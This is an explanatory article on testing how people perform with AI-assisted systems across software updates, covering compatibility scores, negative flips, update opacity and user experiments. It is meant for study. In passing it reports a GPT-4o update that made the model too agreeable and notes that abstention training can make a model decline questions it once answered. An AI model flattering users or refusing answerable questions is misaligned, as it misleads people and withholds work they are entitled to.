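# Testing how people work with an AI-enabled system before each software update

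## Why an update needs testing with its users

A user regression test checks, before each software update is released, whether people do as well with the new version of a system as they did with the old one. The name comes from regression testing, in which programmers check that a change to a program has not broken something that used to work. A user regression test instead measures what people achieve with the program, which matters most when someone acts on its output and is responsible for the result.

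*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. A doctor decides which patients to enrol in a support programme when they leave hospital. The programme is costly but makes patients less likely to return, so she wants to enrol those who would otherwise come back. An AI system predicts who they are and is right 95% of the time. Over a year of use, she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is right 98% of the time but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this, so she keeps accepting the predictions for elderly patients and makes some wrong decisions.

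By the usual measure, the replacement is better because it makes 20 wrong predictions per thousand patients instead of 50. But a wrong prediction only does harm if the doctor acts on it. She could catch some of the 50 because she knew roughly when to doubt the system, but she now has no reason to doubt its predictions for elderly patients. Whether her patients end up better or worse off depends on how many errors she used to catch, which the example doesn't specify. It is a thought experiment modelled on real systems for predicting readmissions, and it can only show that a more accurate replacement could leave patients worse off.

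The doctor's rule about elderly patients is part of her mental model, a user's working belief about what a system does and when to trust it. She is trying to learn the system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. The update moved that boundary and created new errors (also called negative flips), which are cases the old release got right and the new one gets wrong. Her decisions and the system's predictions together determine the team performance, which is distinct from the system's own accuracy. Engineers would also call her an operator, a person who uses or supervises a system and can act on or override its output.

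### What ordinary regression tests measure

Programmers run regression tests because a repair in one place often breaks something in another. NASA's *SWE-191*, in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires project managers to show that a change has not introduced defects into software that had already passed its tests. The team works out which parts of the program the change could affect, reruns the old tests for those parts, and compares the results with the earlier ones. It must resolve any discrepancy before the software passes. Rerunning every test would be safest, but it usually costs too much for even a moderately complex system, so teams pick a subset. One strategy is to pick every test for which the old and changed programs would give different outputs. For safety-critical code, the handbook requires teams to rerun the safety tests even after a minor change.

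*What is regression testing?* (Powell and Smalley, 2025) describes an airline booking system that starts to accept debit cards. The regression test checks that customers can still pay by credit card. People take part in this kind of work as testers, who might look at a website after a layout change and judge whether it still displays properly on different devices. Nobody records whether the tester took longer to find a flight or booked the wrong one.

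The international standard ISO/IEC 90003, as quoted in Squoring's *Regression Testing*, defines regression testing as retesting to verify that a system "still complies with its specified requirements". A regression test can therefore only be as broad as those requirements. The requirements could cover users. For example, if one were that a trained nurse sets the right dose in 99 attempts out of 100, a regression test would have to measure nurses' performance. But NASA's long list of what to include in a regression set (boundary conditions, stress tests, areas with frequent past errors) contains only checks on the software. A requirement for the readmission system might reasonably be "at least 95% accurate", which the 98% replacement meets. The specification could hardly have included the doctor's rule about elderly patients, since she formed it only after a year of use.

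Bansal and colleagues borrow the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes an update after which older programs that depend on the system still run. The doctor's habits depend on the system in much the same way, except that no error message appears when those habits stop working.

AI developers have mostly carried over the software practice. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a blog post in which the same research team explained its work to a wider public, criticized developers for judging upgrades by the model's performance alone, often by its accuracy on benchmark datasets, which are standard collections of test cases. More recently, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes "regression evals" for agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps and use software tools. These evals are banks of tasks that the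 agent already handles, and its pass rate on them should stay near 100%. They run without real users, and a second language model often plays the customer when a task needs one. The guide also recommends "systematic human studies", in which trained raters grade the agent's output, but these don't measure how well a person works with the agent either.

### Three kinds of change

An update can change what the system displays, what it does, or how it divides the work with the person using it. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), a study of whether people notice a new face-recognition model, mentions an example of each kind of change.

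An update can change only what a system displays. In earlier research, some systems gave new explanations after an update while their decisions stayed the same. Someone who had been using the explanations to judge when to trust a decision would have to learn to do so again. An update can also change how a system behaves. After Tesla released a new test version of its Full Self-Driving software in September 2023, one driver's car swerved towards the median of a highway at high speed until the driver took over. The division of work can change too. In citizen-science projects, where members of the public sort and label data for researchers, volunteers became less engaged once the projects brought in automated systems. Even if the automation worked well, it changed what was left for the volunteers to do.

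One update can easily do all three. Distinguishing them still helps a tester, because comparing screenshots of the two releases will catch the first kind and usually miss the second.

A system's behaviour can change a great deal while the screen stays the same. A new model is the obvious cause. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) mentions autocomplete, which may suggest different words for the same typed text after an update to its language model. A new prompt, meaning the written instructions that a developer gives a language model ahead of the user's own words, can have as large an effect. Anthropic revised its prompts many times to get its Claude.ai assistant to search the web for some questions and answer others without searching. For its coding agent, Anthropic now recommends that teams rerun their test tasks whenever they change the instruction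 files that steer the agent, just as they would after a change to code.

Changes to default settings and thresholds are easier to overlook because they look like routine maintenance. If the makers of a navigation app switched its default from the fastest route to the most fuel-efficient one, drivers would see an unfamiliar route on the same map. A threshold is a cut-off, often for how confident the system has to be before it shows a result. Mohanty and colleagues used a threshold of 0.50 to retrieve possible matches for a historical photograph. At 0.60, the list would probably be shorter and have fewer false matches, but it might also leave out the right one.

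### Silent updates and misplaced trust

A silent update is a change to the system that its users are not told about. Mohanty and colleagues attribute much of this practice to the cost of testing. To tell users what has changed, a developer must first test the new model thoroughly in every field where people use it, including fields the developer never planned for. This is often impractical, so users get a vague note or nothing. Amershi and colleagues collected some of the resulting complaints. One person said that a music service's recommendations felt slightly different every week, with no explanation of what had changed. Another observed that some changes to a search engine become noticeable only with use, while others remain completely unknown.

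A user who does not know about an update keeps the old mental model. The result can look like automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without sufficient checking, but trusting a system after testing it is different from never having tested it. In the example, the doctor seems to have watched the system for a year, found it reliable for one group of patients, and reasonably stopped spending time on that group. She then trusted the new release without the same evidence that it was reliable. Telling her about the change in the right terms might be enough to correct her mental model, but someone who had never checked the system would probably need more than a notice.

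### What developers already do around a release

Offline evaluation scores a system on stored cases without live users. The regression evals above are one form of it, and the test that produced the doctor's 98% presumably is too. In an A/B test, the developer gives two releases to randomly chosen groups of live users and compares the outcomes. In a staged rollout, the developer releases an update to a growing share of users and can still withdraw it.

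Offline evaluation happens before the release but involves no people. The other two methods involve real users doing real work, so a fault reaches some of them before anyone can measure it. That may be acceptable for a music service, and an A/B test has the advantage of showing what users do under ordinary conditions. Anthropic lists task completion among the outcomes an A/B test can measure, but warns that results take days or weeks and that it is hard to tell from them why a metric changed.

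The doctor's case is harder. Her system predicts readmission within 30 days, so the first outcomes aren't complete for a month, and an average over all patients can hide errors concentrated in one group. The choice of outcome also matters. Before OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model too agreeable, the offline evaluations generally looked good and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. A user regression test has to measure how well people work with the system rather than how much they like it, and it has to do so before release, on cases where a mistake harms nobody.

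### Two rules for designers

Interface designers have long held that a product should look the same and behave predictably from one day to the next. Amershi and colleagues pointed out that AI components tend to break this rule because their behaviour is probabilistic and changes as they learn. They condensed 168 candidate recommendations from research, industry and the press into 18 guidelines, two of which concern updates. Designers should "limit disruptive changes when updating and adapting the AI system's behaviors" (Guideline 14, "Update and adapt cautiously") and "inform the user when the AI system adds or updates its capabilities" (Guideline 18, "Notify users about changes").

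Both guidelines give design advice but don't specify a test. They don't define how much disruption is too much or provide a way to check whether a user has understood a notice. The team deliberately limited its guidelines to rules that a designer can check by inspecting an interface. To try them out, 49 practitioners each spent about an hour inspecting a feature of a familiar product for places where it followed or broke each guideline.

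That method suits guideline 14 badly, because a single release doesn't show what changed from the last one. One practitioner remarked that it was "a bit difficult to assess this in a single session". In one example the practitioners found, a shopping site switched all its recommendations from tennis equipment to electronics after a single click on a camera. The change was jarring, but it came from the system adapting to its user during a visit rather than from an update. None of the published examples for guideline 14 compares an old release with a new one.

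Microsoft later put the guidelines online with more practical advice. *Update and adapt cautiously* (2021) recommends user research into how changes may disrupt people, and a software tool that checks a new model for new errors. This improves on the 2019 wording. But the tool tests the model without users, and the page doesn't specify how to do the user research, including how many people to test, on which cases, and how large a drop in their performance should stop a release.

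The companion page, Microsoft's *Notify users about changes*, explains that a notice lets users recalibrate their expectations, and warns that an update can make results worse in some domains even when overall performance improves. That warning applies to the doctor. But the guideline itself covers only capabilities, so a message that the system is "now 98% accurate" would arguably satisfy it. If anything, that message would encourage her to trust the system more, including with elderly patients.

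### What the evidence has to answer

Testing an update with its users means checking whether performance changes, whether users notice, and whether they can correct what goes wrong. For the doctor, performance means the enrolment decisions that she and the system reach together, and probably also the time she spends on them. Noticing means realising that the system now makes mistakes on patients it used to get right. To correct a mistake, she needs the patient's records, enough time to make her own prediction, and the authority to overrule the system.

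Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The doctor could notice that something is wrong with the predictions for elderly patients but have no time to make her own. She could also notice nothing while team performance went up, if she had already been accepting nearly every prediction and the new system made fewer errors. Correction is hard to study by waiting for mistakes, because a good system rarely makes them and the right answer may not emerge until weeks later. Researchers therefore often plant errors, called seeded faults, in a test and count how many the operator catches and corrects.

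## How a more accurate system can make its user perform worse

A more accurate system can leave its user worse off for a while, because the errors an update adds harm her work immediately, while removing old errors helps her only once she finds out they are gone. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the full version of the paper with the doctor and the readmission system, developed this idea into a theory.

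The theory covers work in which a system recommends an action for each case and a person either accepts it or does something else. She then sees the result, which depends on whether her action was right and on what it required of her, such as time.

### Compatible updates

Bansal and colleagues use a simple mental model in which the user either trusts the system in a given case or doesn't. An update is *locally compatible* with her mental model if the new release recommends the right action in every case where she trusts the system and the old release was right. If the doctor relies on the system only for elderly patients, only new errors on elderly patients can break local compatibility for her. A colleague who had learned to trust it for younger patients might not notice a problem with the same update.

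A developer with thousands of users usually can't track what each of them trusts. An update is *globally compatible* if the new release is right in every case where the old one was right. It is then locally compatible with any mental model a user could have. But a single new error is enough to break global compatibility, so few real updates will achieve it. Bansal and colleagues therefore measure how close an update comes, using a compatibility score. If h1 is the old release and h2 the new one, then

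C(h1, h2) = (cases that both h1 and h2 get right) ÷ (cases that h1 gets right).

The score is 1 if the update adds no errors and 0 if the new release gets wrong everything that the old one got right. It leaves out cases that the old release got wrong, so it doesn't show how much accuracy improved, and a developer has to report both the score and the improvement in accuracy.

### What new errors cost the user

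Bansal and colleagues also tested the theory on paid players of an online game, and the game's rewards make a useful example. A player earns $0.04 for accepting the system's answer when it is right and loses $0.16 when it is wrong. She can also do the task herself, which always gives the right answer but takes time and earns nothing.

Suppose the old system is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the user has learned exactly which ones. She accepts its answer in those 800 and does the other 200 herself, so she earns 800 × $0.04 = $32. The developer then releases an update that is right in 850 cases. Of its 150 errors, 80 fall among the 800 cases where she trusts it, so C = 720/800 = 0.90. She still accepts its answer in those 800 cases, so she earns 720 × $0.04 − 80 × $0.16 = $16, half as much as before, even though the system's accuracy has risen by five percentage points.

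The new system is also right in 130 of the 200 cases that she does herself, but she doesn't use those answers. Once she has fully relearned the error boundary, she accepts all 850 right answers and earns $34.

That is only $2 per thousand cases more than she earned with the old system, whereas her old habits cost her $16 per thousand. She therefore needs eight cases with the new habits to make up for each case she handled with the old ones. If relearning took 500 cases, she would need another 4,000 to break even, and a similar update before then would put her further behind. (This assumes that she switches all at once. Gradual relearning would cost her less.)

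Each new error in a trusted case costs her $0.20, which is the $0.04 she would have earned plus the $0.16 penalty. At C = 0.80, her earnings fall to zero and she would do equally well without the system. If a wrong answer cost only $0.04, that point would come at C = 0.50. The safe value of C depends on how much a mistake costs, so a developer can't pick one value for every product.

### How compatible ordinary updates are

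Bansal and colleagues simulated updates, without users, to find out what scores ordinary retraining produces. They trained a classifier on 200 past cases, trained its replacement on 5,000, and compared the two. The tasks were to predict whether a convicted person would commit another crime, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small neural network.

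The table gives averages over 500 runs. The ROC area is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case (say, a patient who died) above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Task | ROC area, old | ROC area, new | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Recidivism | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
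| Logistic regression | Mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Recidivism | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every replacement ranked cases better than its predecessor, but each gave wrong answers on at least 24% of the cases its predecessor had got right. The lowest score was on the mortality task, where logistic regression kept only 40% of the right answers. This is odd, since tossing a coin would have kept half. The cut-off, the level of risk at which a classifier starts to predict death, may explain it. The ROC area depends only on how well a classifier ranks patients by risk, so a classifier can rank patients better and still put many of them on the wrong side of the cut-off.

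The mortality task also produced the highest score, with the neural network, so a developer can't guess C from the task. The gain in performance doesn't predict C either, because the neural networks for recidivism and mortality improved by about the same amount but scored 0.53 and 0.76. Going from 200 to 5,000 training cases is probably a bigger change than most updates to a mature product, so I wouldn't expect typical releases to score this badly.

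### Training a new release to keep old right answers

Developers usually train a classifier by minimising a loss, L, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right answer. L depends only on the new classifier and the right answer, so a new error counts exactly as much as an error that the old release also made. Bansal and colleagues add a term, D, which they call dissonance. In cases that the old release got right, D equals L, and in all other cases it is zero. The developer then minimises

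L + λD,

where λ is a number that sets how heavily to penalise new errors. With λ = 1, a mistake counts double if the old release got that case right.

The researchers also tried training the new classifier to imitate the old one's probabilities, either in all cases or only where the old one was right. With imitation in all cases, the new classifier also learns the old one's mistakes. On all three tasks, even the restricted version did worse than penalising new errors. The old classifier was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable, so they were poor targets to imitate.

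Raising λ generally improves compatibility and lowers performance. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers with many values of λ and plotted performance against compatibility. The curve is fairly flat at first, so a developer can often avoid some new errors with almost no loss in performance. It then steepens, and high compatibility can require a large loss. How far to raise λ depends on how quickly users relearn and how much harm they do in the meantime, neither of which the curve shows.

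The penalty treats a new error the same whether or not a particular user will encounter it. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*. They imagine a doctor who specialises in face moles and uses a system that detects skin cancer. An update raises the system's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on face moles to 60%. The doctor may notice and stop trusting the system altogether, or she may not notice and accept more wrong answers than before.

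Their method starts from a rescaled version of the same loss, (1 − λ)L + λD, and gives extra weight to cases from one user's own history. They tried eight ways of setting the weights and, for each user, kept the one that worked best on a held-out part of that user's history. They measured the area under each user's trade-off curve, which is larger when the same compatibility requires giving up less accuracy. The improvement averaged around 20% and exceeded 300% for one user. In a dataset of ten students, however, three had slightly worse results than with the ordinary method.

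These results provide little evidence about trust. In the two datasets with individual users, those users were students whose answers the model was predicting, and none of them relied on its predictions. The method also works only if a user's future cases resemble her past ones. It would give each user a separate model, so a developer who wanted to test every release with its users would have far more releases to test.

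### Negative flips

Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied new errors as "negative flips", usually without considering users. These errors can cause problems even without a user, because other software often processes a model's output and may fail when a correct answer changes. The usual measure is the negative flip rate, which researchers calculate in two ways. Some divide the number of flips by the number of all cases, which gives 8% in the payoff example. Others divide it by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 10%, or 1 − C.

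Researchers first studied negative flips in image recognition. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, then found them across the tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They framed the update as training the best new model that keeps the negative flip rate at zero or under a fixed limit. They approximated a solution with distillation, in which the new model learns partly from the old one's outputs. Bansal and colleagues had found a similar form of imitation less effective on small classifiers. Xie, Lai and colleagues also studied ensembles, which combine several models' predictions.

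Even a small change can cause negative flips. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the training process, produced them in at least 1.55% of cases. In some updates, the flip rate was larger than the gain in accuracy. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which studies image classifiers, identifies new categories as the most likely cause. As the number of categories grows, the right one tends to win by a smaller margin, so a slight shift can make a correct answer wrong. A diagnostic system that learned to recognise extra diseases might therefore get worse at recognising the original ones.

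Language models have the same problem. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive releases of openly available models. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro rose by 2.1 percentage points. But of the 1,245 questions Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, Qwen3 got 365 wrong, so C was about 0.71. In each of their five main comparisons, the new model lost between 25% and 29% of the old model's correct answers on this test. Results on other tests varied far more. The same Qwen update lost only 2.6% on simple maths problems, while an update to another model, Mistral, lost 55% on harder ones and still gained 1.8 points overall.

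I would be careful with the largest figures. Qwen2.5 got fewer than half of the MMLU-Pro questions right and answered them without any written reasoning, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The models were also small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so today's leading systems could have quite different rates.

A user who has learned to check uncertain answers would be fairly safe if flips happened only where the old model had been unsure. Sheng and Lu found this pattern on multiple-choice questions, but it was weaker in maths and weaker still in code. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Accuracy rose clearly in only one of the three examples they report, by 1.8 points. In the other two, the old model's mistakes cancelled the benefit.

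A developer who wants to use C also has to separate real changes from noise. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a change in a patient's test score is real or due to the test's imprecision. The model answers each question several times, and a difference between releases counts only if it clearly exceeds the variation between repeated answers.

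The testing software can also produce apparent flips. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept a video model the same and changed only the program that ran and scored its 506 tests. In each test, the model had to tell a physically possible video from an impossible one under four settings. Fixing a scoring bug moved accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5% but changed the results of 11 tests. A separate, deliberate change to how the program scored the videos raised accuracy to 51.1%, although 114 tests got worse and 100 got better. Comparing only the majority result of each test would have missed 43 of the 114. A developer who computes C from one run per case could make the same kind of mistake.

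Researchers now apply the measure to other kinds of update. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses it in training a model to decline questions it can't answer. This training risks making the model also decline questions it used to answer correctly. In the payoff example, such a refusal would cost the user $0.04 because she would have to do the task herself, whereas a wrong answer would cost her $0.20. If refusals count as lost right answers, a refusal and a wrong answer would lower C by the same amount.

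### Update opacity

A user who meets a new error usually can't tell what has happened. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this update opacity, which he defines as occurring when even an expert who inspects the system can't say why the current version gives a different output from a previous version for the same input. He imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily the right one, so besides weighing the system's judgement against her own, she now has to weigh one version of the system against another.

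The same thing can happen between two copies of a system. If two hospitals each update theirs on their own patients' data, a doctor who works at both may get different answers for the same symptoms on the same day.

Hatherley argues that the usual remedies for opaque systems don't help much here. An explanation of the current output doesn't show the doctor what the previous version would have done. Developers often don't revise a system's documentation when they update it, and even revised documentation tends to be too general to help with a particular patient. And validation measures only how well the system performs on its own.

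He considers three remedies designed for updates. The first is to aim for a high compatibility score, which surprises users less but tends to reduce the gain in performance. The second is to explain why the current version gave this diagnosis when the old version gave a different one to a similar patient. The explanation would only approximate the real reasons, though, and could persuade the doctor to accept a wrong answer. The third is to provide an "update card" that lists what has changed, including the error boundary. Explanations and cards would both give a busy doctor more to read. Until there is a better remedy, he thinks hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions should often prefer simpler systems whose reasoning people can follow.

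One objection is that human experts change their minds too, often without telling anyone. Hatherley's main reply is that a colleague can answer questions about why her advice has changed. He also points out that a small update can change a system's answers dramatically and that one system may influence millions of decisions. I find these convincing reasons to worry more about systems. But his claim that opacity slows relearning is a prediction, and he cites no experiment that measured it.

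He also seems to ask too much of update cards when he objects that they would describe general changes in the model without explaining how its reasoning differs. The user in the payoff example could go straight from $16 to $34 if someone told her which cases had changed, even if she didn't know why. The harder problem is describing the change briefly enough for a person to learn it. Bansal and colleagues point out that an update can move the error boundary in arbitrary ways, and that developers often can't summarise the result in terms people understand.

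### Where the compatibility score misleads

To compute C, a developer needs to know the right answer in every case. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, for which doctors have no universally agreed definition or test. The same problem arises when a language model drafts a letter or summarises a meeting, because many outputs would be acceptable. Sheng and Lu avoided this problem by using questions with a definite answer and code that could be checked with pass-or-fail tests.

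The score also weights all new errors equally. It counts a missed cancer the same as a false alarm, and an error that many users will encounter the same as one that nobody will. In the readmission example, the old system is right for 950 patients in a thousand and the new one makes only 20 errors, so C can't be lower than 930/950, or about 0.98, which looks excellent. But if 100 of the thousand patients are elderly and all 20 errors involve them, the new system is wrong for one elderly patient in five.

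For the same score C, the harm depends on whether the new errors fall in cases where the user trusts the system. Suppose the user in the payoff example had learned to trust the old system on only 500 of the 800 cases it got right. C would still be 0.90, but she would earn $20 if all 80 new errors fell outside those 500 cases and $4 if they all fell inside.

A low score can also be a false alarm, because C counts individual cases, while people learn rules about groups of cases. If the old system was wrong for one elderly patient in a hundred and the new one is wrong for a different one in a hundred, the update introduces new errors, but the doctor's rule about elderly patients works as well as before. Many of the flips caused by a new random seed may be like this.

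C also doesn't account for the display, so an update that changes only the screen gets a perfect score of 1, no matter how much worse people do with it.

New errors do this kind of harm only to people who had learned the old error boundary. In the payoff example, someone who accepted every answer would earn 800 × $0.04 − 200 × $0.16 = $0 with the old system and 850 × $0.04 − 150 × $0.16 = $10 with the new one, even though the same update halves the careful user's earnings. C is 0.90 for both users, so a developer has to watch people work to find out which kind is more common.

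## Experiments in which the system's behaviour changes

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to study how people work with an AI system before and after an update. They chose a game over a real workplace because experts differ in how well they know their job and the accuracy of a system in real use is hard to control. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to inspect objects on an imaginary assembly line with the help of an AI system called Marvin.

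### An update halfway through a game

In each round, the worker saw an object with a particular colour, shape and size, and had to decide whether it was defective. Marvin suggested an answer. The worker could accept it or press "compute", which stood for doing the task herself. The researchers had decided at random which objects were defective, so workers could not get better at spotting defects and could only learn when to trust Marvin. Marvin's mistakes followed a simple rule about the objects' visible features. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square.

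As in the earlier example, workers earned $0.04 for accepting a right answer and lost $0.16 for accepting a wrong one. Marvin was initially right 80% of the time, so a worker had to learn the rule to make money.

The game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 an update made Marvin right 85% of the time. Some workers got an update that left the error boundary where it was, so Marvin presumably just made fewer mistakes inside it. Others got a compatible update that narrowed the boundary. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small ones. The rest got an incompatible update, after which Marvin made mistakes on objects it used to get right. The compatible and incompatible updates both lengthened the rule from two features to three, which was sensible because longer rules are harder to learn and could have lowered scores by themselves.

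Compatible updates improved the workers' results. After the incompatible update, workers did worse than those who had no update, even though their version of Marvin was more accurate. A good number of them must have learned the old error boundary and kept relying on it, because workers who accepted everything would have gained from the extra accuracy, and those who always pressed "compute" would have earned nothing either way.

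The scores rose as workers learned, levelled off, dropped at the update and levelled off again. The second levelling-off came before the game ended, so it took fewer than 75 rounds. The workers found out after every round whether they had been right, whereas the doctor in the readmission example has to wait up to 30 days for each outcome and could make many more decisions before she noticed a pattern. Bansal and colleagues' workshop paper shows the drop as a curve, without group sizes or a significance test, so it is hard to judge how large or certain the effect was.

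The game also made it very hard for workers to earn more after an incompatible update. A worker who knew the new boundary perfectly could earn money in an extra 5% of the remaining 75 rounds, a gain of $0.15 (0.05 × 75 × $0.04). Accepting a single new error cost $0.20, more than the whole gain. The experiment is good evidence that new errors disrupt people who have learned the old ones, but it can't show whether the disruption outweighs the benefit in a job with thousands of cases.

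### Why the same person should use both releases

A developer might prefer a simpler test that compares one group using the old release with another using the new one. If both groups are newcomers, this test can easily give the wrong answer. Newcomers who start with the updated Marvin have no old habits to unlearn. Once they know its error boundary, they can earn $3.40 per hundred rounds, compared with $3.20 for newcomers who have learned the old version's boundary. If both groups had enough time to learn, the test would make the incompatible update look like an improvement, although it made experienced workers do worse.

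Comparing two groups of newcomers shows how well future customers will do with each release. But to measure how an update affects people who already use the system, a tester needs a within-person switch, in which the same people learn the old release and then move to the new one.

A within-person switch also needs fewer people. Some people are simply better at a task than others, and this variation can hide the effect of an update when a tester compares two groups. Comparing each person with herself removes much of it. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of σ with either release, and that a person's scores with the two releases have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the estimated difference is then

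2σ²/n for two separate groups of n people each, and

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n for one group of n people who use both releases.

If ρ is 0.75, 25 people who switch give as precise an answer as two groups of 100.

In a before-and-after comparison, other things change besides the system. People improve with practice or get tired, and the later cases may be harder. Suppose scores rise from 80 to 81 after an update, while people who kept the old release go from 80 to 84 over the same period. Compared with that group, the update lowered scores by three points, but the before-and-after scores alone would suggest a small benefit. A common way to deal with such effects is to have half the participants do things in the opposite order, but that doesn't work here because going from the new release to the old one tests a rollback rather than an update.

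The better solution is to let everyone learn the old release and then choose at random who gets the update. The tester compares how much each group's scores changed. In the example above, this design needs two groups of 50 to match the precision of two groups of 100 newcomers, which is still half as many people. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the workers who had no update served as this kind of comparison group.

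### An unannounced change of face-recognition model

Mohanty and colleagues used real models and a more realistic task. Civil War Photo Sleuth is a website where users try to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War. It searches more than 50,000 photographs for similar faces and ranks the results, and the user decides which, if any, show the same person. The researchers built a copy of the search page and ran it with two of Microsoft's face-recognition models, one from 2017 and one from 2021.

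They recruited 252 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Each person did eight searches, 2,016 in all. For each search, the software picked one of the two models at random and did not show which. Participants had to compare at least three results with the original photograph. After each search they rated the model's accuracy from −100 to 100, and from the second search onwards they also judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search. Wang and Yin (2023) had already studied whether people notice changed explanations, but participants in this experiment saw no explanations.

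Participants were right in 48.87% of 1,764 judgements, about what guessing would achieve. They were right 56.98% of the time when the model had changed and 38.38% of the time when it hadn't. They seem to have favoured the answer "different" whether or not the model had changed. They gave it in about 57% of cases when the model had changed and about 62% when it hadn't, so their answers carried almost no information about the model. Mohanty and colleagues instead interpret the results as people being better at noticing a change than at noticing that nothing has changed. If a tester had only run trials with a real change, most participants would have appeared to notice it.

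This result is surprising because the two models behaved so differently. The old one returned an average of 378 results per search and the new one 20, and the page showed the counts for the current and previous searches side by side. For some participants, the researchers also slowed one model down so that it took 12 seconds instead of three to five. Neither the number of results nor the delay significantly affected people's answers, possibly because nearly every search used a different photograph, so participants could attribute a shorter list to the photograph.

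Mohanty and colleagues report that the answers did depend on how accurate each model had seemed, but they interpret the same coefficient inconsistently. In one place they write that a larger difference in perceived accuracy made people more likely to detect a change, and in another that it made them less likely to.

Participants rated the new model as more accurate, so they could tell that some searches went better than others, but they didn't connect this with a change of model. The table compares how the models performed alone with what people achieved when using them.

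| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone: average precision | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Model alone: recall | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Users: precision | 80.59% | 81.10% |
| Users: recall | 56.05% | 62.64% |
| Users: false positive rate | 25.40% | 27.5% |
| Users: mean rating of the model's accuracy | 18.32 | 33.62 |

Average precision is higher when a model ranks correct matches nearer the top. A user's precision is the share of her declared matches that were correct, and her recall is the share of the correct matches in the search results that she found. Her false positive rate is how often she declared a match when the results contained no correct one. Of these three user measures, only recall differed significantly between the models. It rose by less than seven percentage points, although the model's average precision had nearly doubled.

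Mohanty and colleagues call this improvement minimal, which fairly describes the change in how well people judged the results they saw. But their measure of recall counts only the correct matches that the model retrieved, and the new model retrieved many more. Multiplying the model's recall by the users' recall gives an estimate of the share of all correct matches that people found, which was 0.54 × 0.56 ≈ 0.30 with the old model and 0.76 × 0.63 ≈ 0.48 with the new one. These estimates are rough because the averages come from somewhat different sets of searches. Someone trying to identify a soldier would probably consider this a large improvement, and people would have benefited from it without knowing that the model had changed.

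People also worked differently with the new model. They spent 16.7 seconds less on each search, scrolled through 11.6 fewer results and made one fewer comparison on average, though each comparison took 0.61 seconds longer. The odds that they would declare a match were 46% higher. Much of this could have happened without any change in how people approached the task. A list of 20 results leaves less to scroll through than a list of 378, and people should declare more matches when the list contains more of them.

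Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to what people did. They scrolled through about two more results when they thought it had changed, but the number and length of their comparisons stayed about the same.

The gap in the number of results makes these findings harder to apply to other updates, because it may have changed the amount of work as much as the quality of the help. Mohanty and colleagues could have limited both models to the same number of results, but decided against it because real users would see the full lists. Few updates shorten a list by 95%, so a typical update might be even harder to notice.

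A more serious limitation is that the participants were new to the task and had no time to form habits. Each person used both models, but the model could change from one search to the next, so nobody learned the old one and then moved to the new one. The experiment therefore can't detect the kind of harm Bansal and colleagues found. It also doesn't show whether a long-standing user would notice an update. She would know the old model far better, but nobody would ask her after every search whether it had changed. The researchers also didn't preregister the study (publish their plan in advance) or correct for the number of statistical tests they ran.

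### Telling users about a new model

Civil War Photo Sleuth added the newer model to its live website in April 2023, with a button for switching between the two. Mohanty and colleagues recruited 10 active users of the site, all of them familiar with the old model. Over two weeks, each user investigated 10 photographs with both models and kept a diary. They knew which model was new but had no information about how it differed.

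The users preferred the new model for 54 of the 100 photographs and the old one for 27, and for the other 19 they chose both. Those who liked the new model mostly liked its fewer and closer matches. One user got 574 results from the old model and 17 from the new one for the same photograph, and found the longer list overwhelming. Another enjoyed hunting through long lists and thought the old model was more accurate. A third found a likely match second on the old model's list. The new model's list didn't include it, which would be a new error if the match was correct.

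The users' theories about the two models conflicted. One user thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought the old model considered a wider range of features. Two suspected that the old model paid attention to the soldiers' caps. One came to believe that the new model could read words on the photographs. Two users found the old model slower, although both models took the same time to retrieve results.

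The diaries can't show whether anyone identified photographs more accurately, because the researchers recorded opinions and not results. The group was also small and had volunteered through an advertisement. But the participants had used the old release, and their diaries show how little a notice can achieve if it only announces that a model is new. A doctor who knew that her readmission system had changed might guess which patients it now got wrong, and if she guessed wrong, her decisions about elderly patients would be no safer than before.

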